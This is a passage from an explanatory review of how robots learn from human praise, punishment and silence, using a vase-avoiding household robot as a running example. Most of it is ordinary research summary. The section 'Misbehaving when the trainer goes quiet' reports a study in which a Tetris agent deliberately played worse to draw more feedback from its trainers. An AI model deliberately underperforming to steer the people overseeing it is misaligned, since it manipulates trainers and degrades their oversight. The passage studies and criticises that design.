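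If SABL assumes a balanced trainer, silence multiplies every probability by the same number. The rescaling in step 4 cancels that factor, so silence has no effect.

Loftin and colleagues used that assumption in their first volunteer study, which compared SABL with the skipping and zero-scoring learners. Of the 126 participants, 71 finished training at least one dog. The dog had to learn the correct direction for each of 12 places where a rat could appear. SABL learned all 12 in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for the skipping learner and 19% for the zero-scoring one.

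This is a large advantage, but it cannot come from interpreting silence, because SABL ignored silence. It may come from how the algorithms handle repeated key presses. SABL counts only the last press after each action, so a trainer can correct a mistake immediately, while the other two learners add all the presses together.

### I-SABL: working out the trainer's habits

A robot that interprets silence needs an estimate of how its trainer gives feedback. If it assumes that the trainer mainly punishes, it will treat silence as approval. I-SABL (inferring SABL) estimates μ+ and μ−, the probabilities that the trainer stays silent after a correct and a wrong action, during training. It begins by treating all values from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Where key presses have already made the correct action clear, it can compare how often the trainer stayed silent after correct and wrong actions, then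 use that pattern to interpret silence elsewhere.

The algorithm alternates between estimating the trainer's habits and re-estimating the target behaviour until its answer stops changing. In each situation, it chooses the action with the highest value of

α × (praises − punishments) + β × silences

where the three counts are the responses to that action so far. The weight α is positive. The weight β is negative if the trainer seems to be reward-focused, positive if the trainer seems to be punishment-focused, and close to zero if the trainer seems balanced.

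The second volunteer study compared I-SABL with SABL, which still assumed a balanced trainer. Most of the 43 participants had trained dogs, and 26 finished at least one session. I-SABL learned all 12 directions in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. The two took about equally long to get half or three quarters of the directions right, and I-SABL did better only after that. Loftin and colleagues expected this, because I-SABL needs some clear feedback before it can work out the trainer's habits. The study is the best evidence that silence from real trainers contains usable information, although it was small and many participants dropped out.

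They also tested the algorithms on simulated trainers in a grid of 15 by 15 squares. The robot had to work out which of 48 squares was the goal and which of two kinds of obstacle to avoid, if any, giving 192 possible target behaviours. These are the average numbers of actions before it identified the right one, with the number of praises and punishments it received in brackets:

| Learner | Balanced trainer | Reward-focused trainer | Punishment-focused trainer |
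|---|---|---|---|
| I-SABL | 44 (39) | 69 (54) | 76 (15) |
| SABL, assuming balanced | 47 (41) | 153 (71) | 191 (37) |
| SABL, assuming reward-focused | 67 (60) | 65 (51) | Usually failed |
| SABL, assuming punishment-focused | 66 (58) | Usually failed | 51 (11) |

With a reward-focused trainer, I-SABL needed fewer than half as many actions as the version of SABL that ignored silence. A robot that assumed the opposite strategy did far worse than one that ignored silence, because it treated silence about its mistakes as approval.

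This test is the closest of these to learning about side effects, because the robot could pass through the obstacles and carry on to its goal, as it could after breaking a vase. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) defined the target behaviours with a reward of 1 for the goal and −100 for entering a forbidden obstacle. The robot did not see these rewards and had to rely on the trainer.

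However, it started with a complete list of the kinds of obstacle that might matter, and the simulated trainers followed the formulas the algorithms assumed. If a household robot's list left out vases, it could not identify the right behaviour however often its trainer stayed silent.

### What silence could teach a robot about the vase

Only 2% of actions in the 1,000-action example were harmful, so harmless actions still account for most of the silences. Even at a likelihood ratio of 6.1 to 1, a single silence from the reward-focused trainer raises the probability of harm only to 11%. If the robot recognises that several silences followed the same kind of event, a second raises the probability to 44% and a third to 83%. After 17 silences, harm would be practically certain. A robot that ignored the silences would have about two punishments and one mistaken praise to learn from.

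These figures are calculated from the trainer model, not measured in experiments. They assume that the trainer noticed the vase, and they concern whether an action is wrong, not how bad it is. The robot cannot tell from silence whether the trainer disliked a broken vase or a slow turn.

The rarity of harm may also explain a result that seems to contradict I-SABL's. In Cederborg and colleagues' Pac-Man study, the 26 trainers stayed silent about 30% of the time, and the learner did better when it counted silence as approval, even when the researchers had told trainers that silence would count as criticism. But most of the moves were sensible, and a learner that treated every move as approved also beat one that treated every move as disapproved. Counting silence as approval can therefore improve average performance while hiding a few harmful actions.

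Instructions did not make silence more useful. On the harder of the two boards, the learner averaged 413 points when the researchers gave trainers no guidance about silence, 410 when they told trainers it would count as criticism, and 371 when they told trainers it would count as approval.

### When the trainer stops paying attention

A tired trainer stays silent whatever the robot does. If a is the probability that the trainer is paying attention, and an inattentive trainer never responds, then

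P(silence) = (1 − a) + a × P(silence if attentive)

If the reward-focused trainer's attention falls to an eighth of its original level, the rate of silence rises from 86% to 98% after harmful actions and from 14% to 89% after harmless ones. Silence is then only 1.1 times as likely after a harmful action as after a harmless one, down from 6.1 times, and about 19 late silences provide as much evidence as one early silence. Praise and punishment become rarer but keep their likelihood ratio of 19 to 1, as long as the trainer does not also make more mistakes.

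Interpreting silence can therefore compensate for positivity bias but not for fatigue, and a robot that doesn't account for the drop in attention may do worse than one that ignores silence. Late in the session, a harmless action such as crossing an empty floor draws about eight silences for every praise. If the robot still treats each silence as 6.1-to-1 evidence against the action, the eight silences outweigh the praise and the robot learns that the action is wrong.

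I-SABL would only partly avoid this, because it estimates one pair of μ values for the whole session. If the trainer's response rate halves each quarter, silence averaged over the session is about 1.6 times as likely after a wrong action as after a correct one. That ratio is too low for the first quarter and too high for the last. Even at 1.6, eight silences would outweigh one instance of praise.

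Trainers can also change what they mean by silence. In work by Loftin and colleagues, one participant praised every correct move at first and only some later, while ignoring mistakes throughout. Another allowed mistakes early on and punished them once the dog had learned the task. The second trainer's silence could mean a move was wrong early on, but later it probably meant the move was right. Loftin and colleagues suggest extending their model to cover such changes but have not tested this.

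The robot would interpret silence better if it knew when the trainer was watching. Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019) note in *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* that earlier methods treated silence the same way whether the trainer was absent or was watching and choosing not to respond. A robot with a camera could count silence as evidence only while the trainer was looking at it, but none of these studies tried that.

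Another approach changes how the robot acts instead of how it interprets silence. In *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration* (Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2018), a robot learned to push a cup across a table without knocking it off. While someone watched, the robot divided its time between actions that person had not yet seen and actions they had approved. When nobody was watching, it kept to approved actions where it could.

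In simulation, an algorithm that accounted for whether the teacher was watching earned more reward over 100 attempts than an ordinary version. The gain was 44% when the teacher watched only 20 attempts, but 6% when the teacher watched all of them. With a physical robot and ten usable participants, the difference was not significant. The researchers also told the robot when people were watching rather than having it detect this itself.

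Keeping to approved actions would not protect a vase if the trainer, thinking only about cups, had praised the direct route.

### COACH: better or worse than usual

COACH, the algorithm from *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, interprets feedback as a judgement of whether an action was better or worse than the robot's current behaviour. It changes the robot's policy directly, using the rule

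Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the robot takes action a in state s, and θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine this probability. The feedback is f, and α sets the size of each change to θ (it is unrelated to I-SABL's α). The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. Praise therefore makes the action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and silence (f = 0) changes nothing.

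Suppose the robot is equally likely to drive past the vase or go round it. With a step size of 1 and a common formula for turning θ into probabilities, one punishment lowers the probability of the direct route from 50% to 27%. If the trainer then says nothing, the probability stays at 27%.

This suits trainers who gradually stop praising an action once the robot has adopted it. The robot keeps what it has learned, whereas a learner that scores silence as zero would lower the action's average each time it went unpraised.

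TAMER also ignores silence, but weaker praise can make it unlearn an action. The researchers used TAMER to teach a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving it a series of rapid rewards, and then to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When the robot saw both, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward. TAMER had predicted a higher reward for staying still, so the single reward lowered the value of staying below that of driving. Under COACH, any praise makes the action more likely.

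With COACH, the same robot learned five behaviours, such as following the ball, in under two minutes each. It learned three of them with TAMER. But the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used strategies that COACH was designed for, so the test does not show how well COACH works with ordinary trainers.

COACH is also mathematically robust to one kind of positivity bias. If a trainer adds the same bonus to the feedback for every action in a state, the average update stays the same. Withholding punishment does change the average update, because it affects only wrong actions. In the trainer model, a balanced trainer's feedback averages +0.81 for a correct action and −0.81 for a wrong one, while a reward-focused trainer's averages +0.85 and −0.05. The gap shrinks from 1.62 to 0.90, so the robot still learns in the right direction, but more slowly.

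That works only if the robot tries both routes. If it nearly always drives past the vase, the reward-focused trainer mostly stays silent and the policy hardly changes. COACH therefore works well when trainers give less praise after the robot has learned something, but poorly when they never express disapproval.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* classifies COACH as guidance that works alongside a reward. COACH's designers believe it could easily learn from a task reward too, as the cup-carrying robot would need to, but they did not test this.

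### Turning praise into punishment

Eggers and colleagues, who also ran the cute-robot study, tried to correct positivity bias by changing the feedback. Their algorithm, Stochastic TAMER, keeps a score of how appropriate the trainer's feedback is. The score drops when the trainer praises an action that is poor according to the environment's own reward. If the score falls below a threshold, the algorithm randomly turns some praise into punishment, with a probability that rises while the score stays low.

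They tested it in Wumpus World, a small grid game in which a robot has to reach treasure while avoiding holes and a monster. They ran three trials and compared the algorithm with ordinary TAMER over ten attempts at the game:

| Feedback | Result |
|---|---|
| Half of it positive | Stochastic TAMER scored higher overall and first had a positive score on the sixth attempt |
| Two thirds of it positive | TAMER never scored above −18, while Stochastic TAMER did better but stayed below zero |
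| Optimal | Both scored the same |

The results suggest that random punishment can free a robot from bad habits that praise has reinforced. But the test was very small, and Eggers and colleagues say time constraints limited it.

A bigger problem for avoiding side effects is that the algorithm needs a reward that already distinguishes good actions from bad ones. The cup-carrying robot's reward covers only speed, so the algorithm would treat praise for driving past the vase as correct and praise for going round it as a mistake. It could give a careful trainer a low score, and would then turn some of that trainer's praise for the safe route into punishment.

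Random flipping also works poorly for the reward-focused trainer, who rarely praises knocks. In the 1,000-action example, turning 10% of that trainer's praise into punishment would punish about 84 harmless actions and, on average, less than a tenth of one knock. It would not change the silences, which contain most of the useful evidence.

### Estimating bias from other evidence

More recent methods estimate how unreliable a source of feedback is and adjust for it. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) does this for an automated evaluator that judges from a screenshot whether a program has completed its task. The paper measures how often the evaluator accepts failures and rejects successes, then uses those rates to correct the reward. It describes accepted failures as especially harmful because they reinforce the wrong behaviour, while rejected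 successes mainly slow learning.

A standard correction shows how this could work with a lenient trainer. Score approval as r = 1 and disapproval as r = 0. If the trainer approves a fraction e₁ of bad actions and rejects a fraction e₂ of good ones, the corrected score is

(r − e₁) / (1 − e₁ − e₂)

The corrected reward averages 1 for good actions and 0 for bad ones. If e₁ is 0.4 and e₂ is 0.05, approval counts as about 1.09 and disapproval as about −0.73, so the rarer disapproval carries much more weight. To estimate e₁ for side effects, researchers could show the trainer clips in which they already knew what the robot had damaged. The robot would need known answers only for these clips, whereas Stochastic TAMER also needs them for everything the robot does later. This proposal is by analogy, and the formula covers only actions that the trainer judges, not silence.

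Knowing the bias in advance also mattered in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), which estimates a language model's quality when satisfied and dissatisfied users are not equally likely to leave feedback. With prior information from the system's operators, the estimate's error stayed between 0.04 and 0.13 as the researchers increased the strength of this bias from 1 (none) to 30, while most of the other methods steadily got worse. For a household robot, the equivalent would be a reasonable estimate of μ+ and μ− before training begins.

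If several people train the robot, it can compare their feedback. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a method that learns how far to trust each person's preferences and can reverse those of someone who is consistently wrong. In a simulated walking task, feedback from such a person was more useful than feedback from someone who answered at random. But comparison would not reveal a bias that all the trainers share. If the whole household ignores scuffed skirting boards, its members will agree and look reliable.

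A trainer may also pay attention to some things and not others, which a single value of a cannot represent. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) addresses this for a robot that learns from demonstrations, assuming that a person's goals stay the same but their attention to each feature of the task can change. The robot gives more weight to what a demonstration reveals about features the researchers had told the person to attend to. Such a robot would not conclude that its owner cares little about the vase just because an early demonstration passed close to it. The researchers set the attention levels using simulated people, and the method has not been adapted to praise, punishment and silence.

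## Robot behaviour and interfaces that draw out more feedback

Silence from a trainer who has stopped watching carries almost no information, however well the robot interprets it. Changing the robot's behaviour or the trainer's interface can instead draw out more feedback. Researchers have tried this in a baking game, Tetris and Super Mario. They mostly counted praise and punishment together, or measured only how well the learner did, so their experiments provide more evidence about feedback decline than about positivity bias. None of the tasks involved true side effects, so every application to the vase below is an inference.

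### A separate channel for encouragement

In Sophie's Kitchen, the cake-baking game, some of the praise seemed meant to encourage Sophie rather than to judge what she had just done. Thomaz and Breazeal (2005), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, therefore proposed three separate channels for feedback, pointing Sophie towards an object, and encouragement. The encouragement channel targets positivity bias by letting trainers be kind without marking a mistake as correct.

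A separate channel for encouragement lowers the share of praise in the ratings but doesn't add punishment. Suppose a trainer sends 70 positive messages and 30 negative ones, and 20 of the positive ones are encouragement. Moving those 20 to the separate channel leaves 50 positive ratings and the same 30 negative ones, so the share of praise falls from 70% to about 63%.

That could still affect whether the robot goes round the vase. If a trainer presses "bad" after a knock and then "good" to encourage the robot, a penalty learner that averages the two labels learns a penalty of 5. This is less than the six extra moves needed to go round, so the robot doesn't. If the "good" goes to a separate channel that the penalty learner doesn't use, the penalty is 10 and the robot goes round.

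Thomaz and Breazeal's program still treated encouragement like any other reward, rather than ignoring it, because they first wanted to find out whether people would use the channel. The later experiment that Cederborg and colleagues cite suggests that people would. People might also punish more freely if they can follow the punishment with encouragement, but none of this work shows that they do.

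### Making punishment visibly work

Thomaz and Breazeal added the undo response because Sophie had not visibly reacted to punishment. When a message fell below −0.25 on a scale from −1 to +1, the program lowered the action's value as before and then, where possible, chose the opposite action. For example, if Sophie had just picked up the eggs, it put them down again.

Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis with the same title, tested the undo response with 97 people who played the game online:

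| Average per player | Ordinary program | With undo | p-value (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 6.94 | 4.37 | < 0.001 |
| Failed attempts before the first cake | 6.40 | 3.87 | < 0.001 |
| Actions before the first cake | 209 | 165 | 0.01 |
| Total actions | 256 | 224 | 0.095 |
| Different states visited | 48.3 | 42.0 | 0.01 |

A failed attempt was one that ended in a "disaster", such as putting the eggs in the oven, so the 37% drop is encouraging if the aim is for robots to do less harm. But these results do not include the number of negative messages, so they don't show whether people punished more once punishment had a visible effect. The undo response could have produced the whole improvement with no extra punishment, because each negative message now got Sophie out of trouble immediately as well as changing what Sophie would do in future.

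The second job requires an action that can be reversed. Sophie could undo turning, picking up and putting down, but not using one object on another, such as stirring the mixture with the spoon. A robot heading for a vase could back away if the trainer pressed "bad" early enough. After the collision, reversing the last move would not repair the vase and would take the robot back through the broken pieces.

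The robot could still respond visibly in another way, such as by stopping. The response should show that the punishment worked without suggesting that it hurt. A guilty posture or a cry of pain, like those in the earlier experiments, might discourage further punishment.

Besides undoing an action, a robot can respond to disapproval by letting the teacher show it what to do instead. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback for a Social Learning Agent*, argue that negative feedback concerns both the past action and what should happen next. Thomaz's thesis describes a response of this kind, built for a physical robot called Leonardo. After demonstrating a task, Leonardo leans forward with its ears perked and waits for feedback. If the teacher says "no", it expects the teacher to lead it through the rest of the task, and it learns from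 the completed version. Leonardo's posture invites disapproval when the teacher can easily give it, but only after the demonstration, when any damage has already happened.

### Objecting before the robot acts

Thomaz and Breazeal also used gaze to show what Sophie might do next. Before acting, Sophie looked for one second at the object involved in each candidate action, so a long hesitation indicated uncertainty about which action to take. In Thomaz's thesis, people whose Sophie used gaze gave more guidance when it had many options, and less when it had few, than people whose Sophie did not. Guidance meant pointing out an object to use, not praise or punishment.

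*Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* applies a similar idea to evaluative feedback. It adds two buttons to TAMER's usual pair, so that trainers can praise or punish what the robot signals it is about to do. The robot learns from this feedback through the same mechanism it uses for completed actions. The design is unusually well suited to preventing side effects, because a robot that turned towards the vase and paused could receive disapproval before it broke the vase.

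Deciding when to pause is difficult. If a penalty learner predicts no damage anywhere, nothing in particular prompts the robot to pause at the vase. The robot could pause before anything unfamiliar, but stopping at every new chair leg would make it slow to deliver a cup and might make the trainer impatient.

### Telling trainers something different

Changing the instructions is much easier than changing the robot, but it did not help in the Tetris experiment by Knox and colleagues. Telling people that they were critiquing a recording neither changed how often they gave feedback nor produced agents that played better. A Bayesian analysis of the agents' final performance favoured "no difference" by a factor of 4.28. Designers therefore probably gain little from hiding that the robot is learning.

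The wording of the request may matter more. In a later experiment, Knox and colleagues asked people to give feedback only if they felt it was necessary, and the response rate fell. The researchers had hoped for this, because the rate in the first experiment was so high that other designs could hardly raise it. The wording may not explain the whole drop, since the two experiments had different participants and their instructions also differed in other ways.

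If it does explain most of it, designers should ask trainers to judge every move rather than let them decide when feedback is needed. That would help with feedback decline but probably not with positivity bias. Praise outweighed punishment in every group of both experiments when repeated key presses were counted. Telling trainers to press "bad" whenever the robot disturbs anything in the room would target side effects more directly, because it would change what trainers look for, but neither experiment included anything like this.

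### Misbehaving when the trainer goes quiet

Knox and colleagues' second experiment tested whether a Tetris-playing agent could get more feedback from its trainers by making worse moves whenever feedback dropped. They expected this to work, and they expected the agent to learn more from the extra feedback.

The program tracked how often the trainer had responded recently. After each move, it updated two numbers:

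a ← 0.2a + (1 if the trainer responded, 0 if not)
b ← 0.2b + 1

The feedback frequency was a / b, which is 1 for a trainer who has responded to a long run of moves. One silence cuts it to 0.2 and a second to 0.04, while a key press straight after the first silence brings it back to 0.84. The program therefore reacted to very short lapses in feedback.

At each move, the player ranked the possible placements by predicted feedback. It then chose at random among the best, the second best, the one a quarter of the way down the list, the middle one and the worst. It was more likely to choose a poor placement when feedback was less frequent.

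Knox and colleagues assigned 30 people to this reactive player and 19 to an ordinary TAMER player that always took the best placement. Another 30 trained a player whose mistakes depended on how often someone in the reactive group gave feedback. That player misbehaved about as much as the reactive one, but its own trainer's silence did not cause the mistakes.

Feedback frequency did not differ significantly between the groups. The marginal increase described earlier was among successful trainers, whose players could consistently clear more than ten lines. Only 10 of these trainers had the reactive player, and 16 had the ordinary one. Knox and colleagues analysed them separately because a deliberate mistake is hard to notice in a player that is always bad. In the paper's introduction, they state that the method increases feedback, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

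The misbehaving players also learned less. Across all trainers, the ordinary player ended up significantly better than the reactive one (p = 0.015) and the one with unconnected mistakes (p = 0.024). Knox and colleagues suggest that feedback on poor moves helps a player tell mediocre placements from terrible ones, whereas good play depends on choosing between the best few. Alternatively, the mistakes may have frustrated people, who then gave worse feedback.

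The first explanation is less of a worry for a penalty learner, which needs examples of bad actions. If a robot makes more mistakes, its trainer will punish it more often, even if the trainer's way of giving feedback stays the same. However, a household robot that made mistakes to draw feedback would break real objects, whereas a badly placed Tetris block does no damage. One broken vase may be worse for the owner than many slow deliveries.

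It would also tend to make uninformative mistakes, because the action TAMER ranks lowest is one the trainer has already taught it to expect punishment for. A robot that chose such actions on purpose would hit the vases it already knew about and learn nothing about harms nobody had punished yet.

Reward-focused trainers would make the problem worse. If the robot knocks over a vase and the trainer shows displeasure by withholding praise, the robot detects a drop in feedback and misbehaves again. The trainer stays silent again, so the robot keeps misbehaving.

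A safer version would use deliberate mistakes to measure the trainer's attention instead of punishing inattention, and would limit them to ones the robot can correct, such as stopping a metre short of the table. An objection would show that the trainer was watching, so the robot could give more weight to their silence at other times. This use of mistakes is untested.

### Showing the trainer a graph

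People may also give more feedback if they can see how the learner is doing. *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) tested two graphs shown above the Tetris board. One showed how many lines the learner had cleared in each game. The other showed how uncertain it was about each move. Both were meant to keep trainers involved so that their feedback would not decline.

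The uncertainty graph measured how far the current state was from states that had already received feedback:

U = 0.55d₁ + 0.3d₂ + 0.15d₃

Here d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances to the three nearest such states. Suppose they are 1, 2 and 4. The uncertainty is then 0.55 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.75. If the trainer presses either key, the current state is added at a distance of 0, so the three nearest distances become 0, 1 and 2, and the uncertainty drops to 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Praise and punishment shrink the bar by the same amount, whether or not they are deserved.

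Participants trained their players over the internet, as often as they liked for seven days. Li and colleagues analysed 51 people, and the first three rows of results below are relative to the group with no graph:

| | No graph (16 people) | Uncertainty graph (19) | Performance graph (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | 1 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Moves trained | 1 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| Key presses | 1 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
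| Lines cleared per game after training | 927 | 645 | 1,242 |

Both graphs significantly increased the number of key presses, and trainers who saw either graph kept giving feedback for longer. Feedback declined most slowly with the uncertainty graph.

More total feedback did not always mean closer supervision. Trainers who saw the uncertainty graph pressed keys about 1.4 times as often per move as normal, but those who saw the performance graph pressed them only about 0.3 times as often. These figures are rough because they divide one group average by another. A good Tetris player may not need a comment on every move, but a household robot can break something on any move, and a trainer who watches for longer while responding to fewer actions could miss more of the damage.

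The two graphs seemed to have opposite effects on the players' skill, although neither group differed significantly from the group with no graph (p = 0.24 for uncertainty and 0.27 for performance). Li and colleagues summarise the pattern with the management saying "you get what you measure", since each group improved on the measure it saw, either by reducing uncertainty or by raising performance.

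The researchers simulated distracted trainers to explain why more feedback might make a player worse. They took the records from the group with no graph and, wherever a trainer had stayed silent, added random praise or punishment with a fixed probability. With a probability of 25%, the simulated players came close to the real uncertainty group in both final skill and average uncertainty. After the first 400 moves, a probability of 50% fitted the uncertainty better, as if people had pressed keys more carelessly once the player stopped improving. Careless key presses could therefore explain the result, but the simulation doesn't show that people made them.

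Such key presses would be bad for a penalty learner. Suppose that a graph turns a quarter of the reward-focused trainer's silences in the 1,000-action example into random key presses:

| | Without the graph | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Knocks punished | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Knocks praised | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Harmless actions punished | 4.9 | 22.1 |
| Share of punishments deserved | 28% | 16% |
| Average penalty for a knock | 6.8 | 5.7 |

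The trainer punishes twice as many knocks as before, but the average penalty falls below 6, so the robot goes back to driving through the vase. These calculated figures assume that the trainer treats every silence as a moment with nothing to say. They show why an increase in punishments, even deserved ones, is not enough to call an interface a success.

A performance graph has a different weakness. For the cup-carrying robot, it would show cups delivered, which would draw the trainer's attention away from vases. A graph of speed would also make a robot that had learned no penalties look good, since such a robot takes the shortest route. A graph of damage would avoid this, but to draw it the robot would already have to recognise damage, which it needs the trainer to teach it.

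Personality may also affect how people respond to these graphs. Trainers who scored higher on empathy gave more feedback with the performance graph (r = 0.60), and their players performed worse with the uncertainty graph (r = −0.73). An empathetic person might be more eager to relieve the player's apparent uncertainty. But Li and colleagues tested 24 such correlations in small groups, so one or two could easily be due to chance.

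### Competition between trainers

Earlier studies by the same research group found that people gave more feedback, and trained better learners, when they could see how their learner ranked against other people's. The museum study in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* tested this with families and friends training their own Mario players in the same room. All four versions of its interface had a performance graph, and two added a leaderboard with the first name, rank and latest score of everyone in the group. Because the leaderboard used the latest score instead of the best one, the ranks kept changing.

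*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* reports that trainers with a leaderboard seemed to give more feedback during the first 1,000 steps, but the difference was not significant, and the leaderboard did not prevent the later decline. The leaderboard may have added little because every trainer already had a performance graph. The 15-minute limit also stopped keen trainers from continuing, whereas in Tetris the performance graph had its largest effect by getting trainers to train for longer.

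Competition significantly raised the players' final scores, and the benefit was largest among the players that reached the hardest level. If people gave about as much feedback as before and Mario learned more from it, the feedback was probably better, perhaps because people were concentrating harder.

Trainers' focus depends on the score, so competition could help with side effects only if the score counted them. Mario loses 10 points for dying, so a trainer who wants to win has a reason to punish a jump into a pit. A leaderboard for cup deliveries would give trainers no reason to punish a robot for breaking a vase, and could make them reluctant to, since a robot that goes round the vase delivers fewer cups.

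A physical robot may hold people's attention without a contest. Tarakli (2026) had primary school pupils teach robots in their classrooms and found that they were more engaged than when they practised alone, and in some cases remembered more of the material. In a separate experiment, people who were more involved in the teaching felt more invested in it, but whether they viewed the robot positively depended strongly on its behaviour and transparency. An engaged trainer is more likely to notice the robot's mistakes, but fondness for the robot, like a cute face, might make the same trainer less willing to punish it.

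### Reading the trainer's face

Facial feedback could address both trainer fatigue and positivity bias. Trainers who are tired of pressing keys may still smile and frown, so a robot that could read those expressions would get feedback without any effort from the trainer. It might also pick up disapproval that a lenient trainer feels but does not express with a key.

In the museum study, cameras filmed everyone, and in two of the four versions the researchers told people that their facial expressions would also train Mario, although only the keys did. These people still pressed the keys about as often as the others, but the instruction made them move their mouths more. The leaderboard made people more expressive across almost the whole face.

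The researchers then trained a neural network to tell from a two-second clip, centred on a key press, whether the person had praised or punished Mario. They always tested it on people it had not seen before. It correctly identified these shares of the key presses:

| Version of the interface | Praise | Punishment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 62% | 69% | 66% |
| Told to use facial expressions | 65% | 73% | 70% |
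| Leaderboard | 75% | 70% | 73% |
| Both | 79% | 75% | 78% |

Random guessing was right about half the time. The network did best when people were competing and exaggerating their expressions on purpose. The "keys only" row is closest to the situation of an owner at home who is not performing for a camera.

The researchers tested whether Mario could learn from faces alone by replaying the recorded training sessions and replacing each key press with the network's prediction. In three versions, the resulting players did only slightly better than players trained on random feedback. In the version with both changes, they scored about 10 points, compared with about 20 for players trained on the real key presses reduced to "good" or "bad". Both scores were low, since finishing a single level earned 100 points.

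Part of the problem was that plain "good" and "bad" labels left out how strong the feedback was. Mario's performance dipped when people began teaching harder behaviour. It recovered with the original feedback, in which several key presses counted for more than one, but not with the plain labels, even when they were perfectly accurate. Strength would also matter for side effects, because the robot has to learn that a broken vase is worse than a dirty rug. The researchers suggest training a network to predict how strong the feedback is, as well as whether it is positive.

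The main limitation for a system that learns from penalties is that the network was trained only on moments when someone had pressed a key. It learned to tell praising faces from punishing ones, not to recognise when a silent trainer had an opinion. The study therefore does not show that a face reveals disapproval the trainer withholds. People also smile and frown for reasons unrelated to the robot, and the researchers had to discard recordings of people who were talking, chewing gum or covering their faces, all of which are normal at home.

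One earlier experiment did use facial expressions during learning. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* describes work by Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton in which a program learned from a user's expressions which grip to select, and so needed less explicit feedback. The experiment had only one user, who was well practised.

Even if the network worked equally well during silences, most of its reports of disapproval would be wrong, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose, generously, that the trainer's face shows disapproval after each of the 20 knocks and approval after each of the 980 harmless actions. At the "keys only" accuracy, the network would report disapproval after about 14 of the knocks and 372 of the harmless actions, so under 4% of those reports would be right. At the best accuracy, it would report disapproval after 15 knocks and 206 harmless actions, and about 7% would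 be right. The reward-focused trainer's key presses are far more reliable, at 28%.

However, the network would detect many more of the 20 knocks than that trainer, who punishes only about two of them. A robot might do better to ask what was wrong when it sees a frown than to treat the frown as a punishment. At the best accuracy, it would have to ask about 221 actions out of 1,000 to find 15 of the knocks, which is still enough questions to tire most people.

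## Asking the trainer about chosen actions

A robot can also ask the trainer. It could pause beside the vase, show the question "Is it all right to drive through here?" and wait for a yes or a no, so that silence is no longer the easiest response. In the trainer model of Loftin and colleagues, a compulsory question sets both probabilities of silence to zero. A trainer who had stayed silent only because it was easier would then disapprove of 95% of the knocks the robot asked about.

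A lenient trainer can still press "yes". Coroiu and colleagues compared prompted and unprompted feedback in virtual reality. Their 44 participants sorted crates while a robot carried the crates back and forth, crossing the paths of two other robots. Participants gave a thumbs up or down on whether the robot had kept enough distance from others. The question appeared after every third crate for 21 participants, and the other 23 opened it whenever they liked.

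| | Prompted | Unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per person | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share of answers that were positive | 93% | 78% |

Multiplying these averages gives roughly 0.6 negative answers per person with prompts and 1.2 without, even though the prompts nearly doubled the number of answers.

Timing may explain much of this. The prompt appeared as the robot finished a delivery, when a close pass might already be over, whereas people who open the question themselves often have a reason to. Unprompted answers also matched people's later ratings of how safe they had felt better than prompted answers did. Coroiu and colleagues add that a safety stop prevented every collision, so the distance was always technically sufficient. The 93% shows that asking more often need not produce more disapproval, but for these reasons it does not prove leniency.

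By contrast, Ho and colleagues found no positivity bias in the garden experiment, where people had to judge every step into the garden. A question probably helps most when it is about the harmful action itself.

### Why random questions find so little

If 2% of the robot's actions are harmful, 100 questions about randomly chosen actions will cover two harmful ones on average, and 13% of the time they will cover none. A trainer who errs 5% of the time will correctly disapprove of an average of 1.9 harmful actions and mistakenly disapprove of 4.9 harmless ones. To collect the 17 correct disapprovals that the balanced trainer gave in the 1,000-action example, the robot would have to ask roughly 900 questions.

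### How adaptive feedback selection works

Anand and Saisubramanian designed adaptive feedback selection, the method in *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*, to aim questions at places where the robot's predictions have been wrong. The method also chooses a format for each round of questions, such as approval or a demonstration. It works as follows:

1. The robot groups similar states. In the vase test there are three groups: floor with no vase, vases on carpet, and vases on hard floor.
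2. It divides the first round of questions equally between the groups. In later rounds, groups where its predictions were further from the trainer's answers get more questions, and every group gets at least one.
3. It chooses a format by weighing information gain, the effort each format takes and the chance of a reply.
4. It asks, adds the answers to its records and retrains its model, which predicts no damage, mild damage or severe damage for each action. These predictions become penalties of 0, 5 and 10.
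5. It repeats this until it has used up its budget of questions or its predictions are close enough to the answers. Then it plans its route with the new penalties.

The robot measures the gap between answers and predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = sum over labels l of p(l) × log[p(l) / q(l)]

p(l) is the share of a state's actions that the trainer gives label l, and q(l) is the share the model predicted. Suppose the model predicts that all four actions in a state are safe, and the trainer reports that one causes severe damage. D is then infinite because the model gave severe damage a probability of zero, so a working program has to add a little probability to every label. If the prediction is instead 98% safe, 1% mild and 1% severe, D is 0.60. If the gaps in the three groups are 0.6, 0.2 and 0, the groups get 7, 2 and 1 of the next ten questions.

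Much of the benefit comes from the grouping. A third of the first questions concern vases on hard floor, even if those make up only 2% of the places the robot visits. But the grouping works only because the researchers had included vases and carpet in the robot's description of the room.

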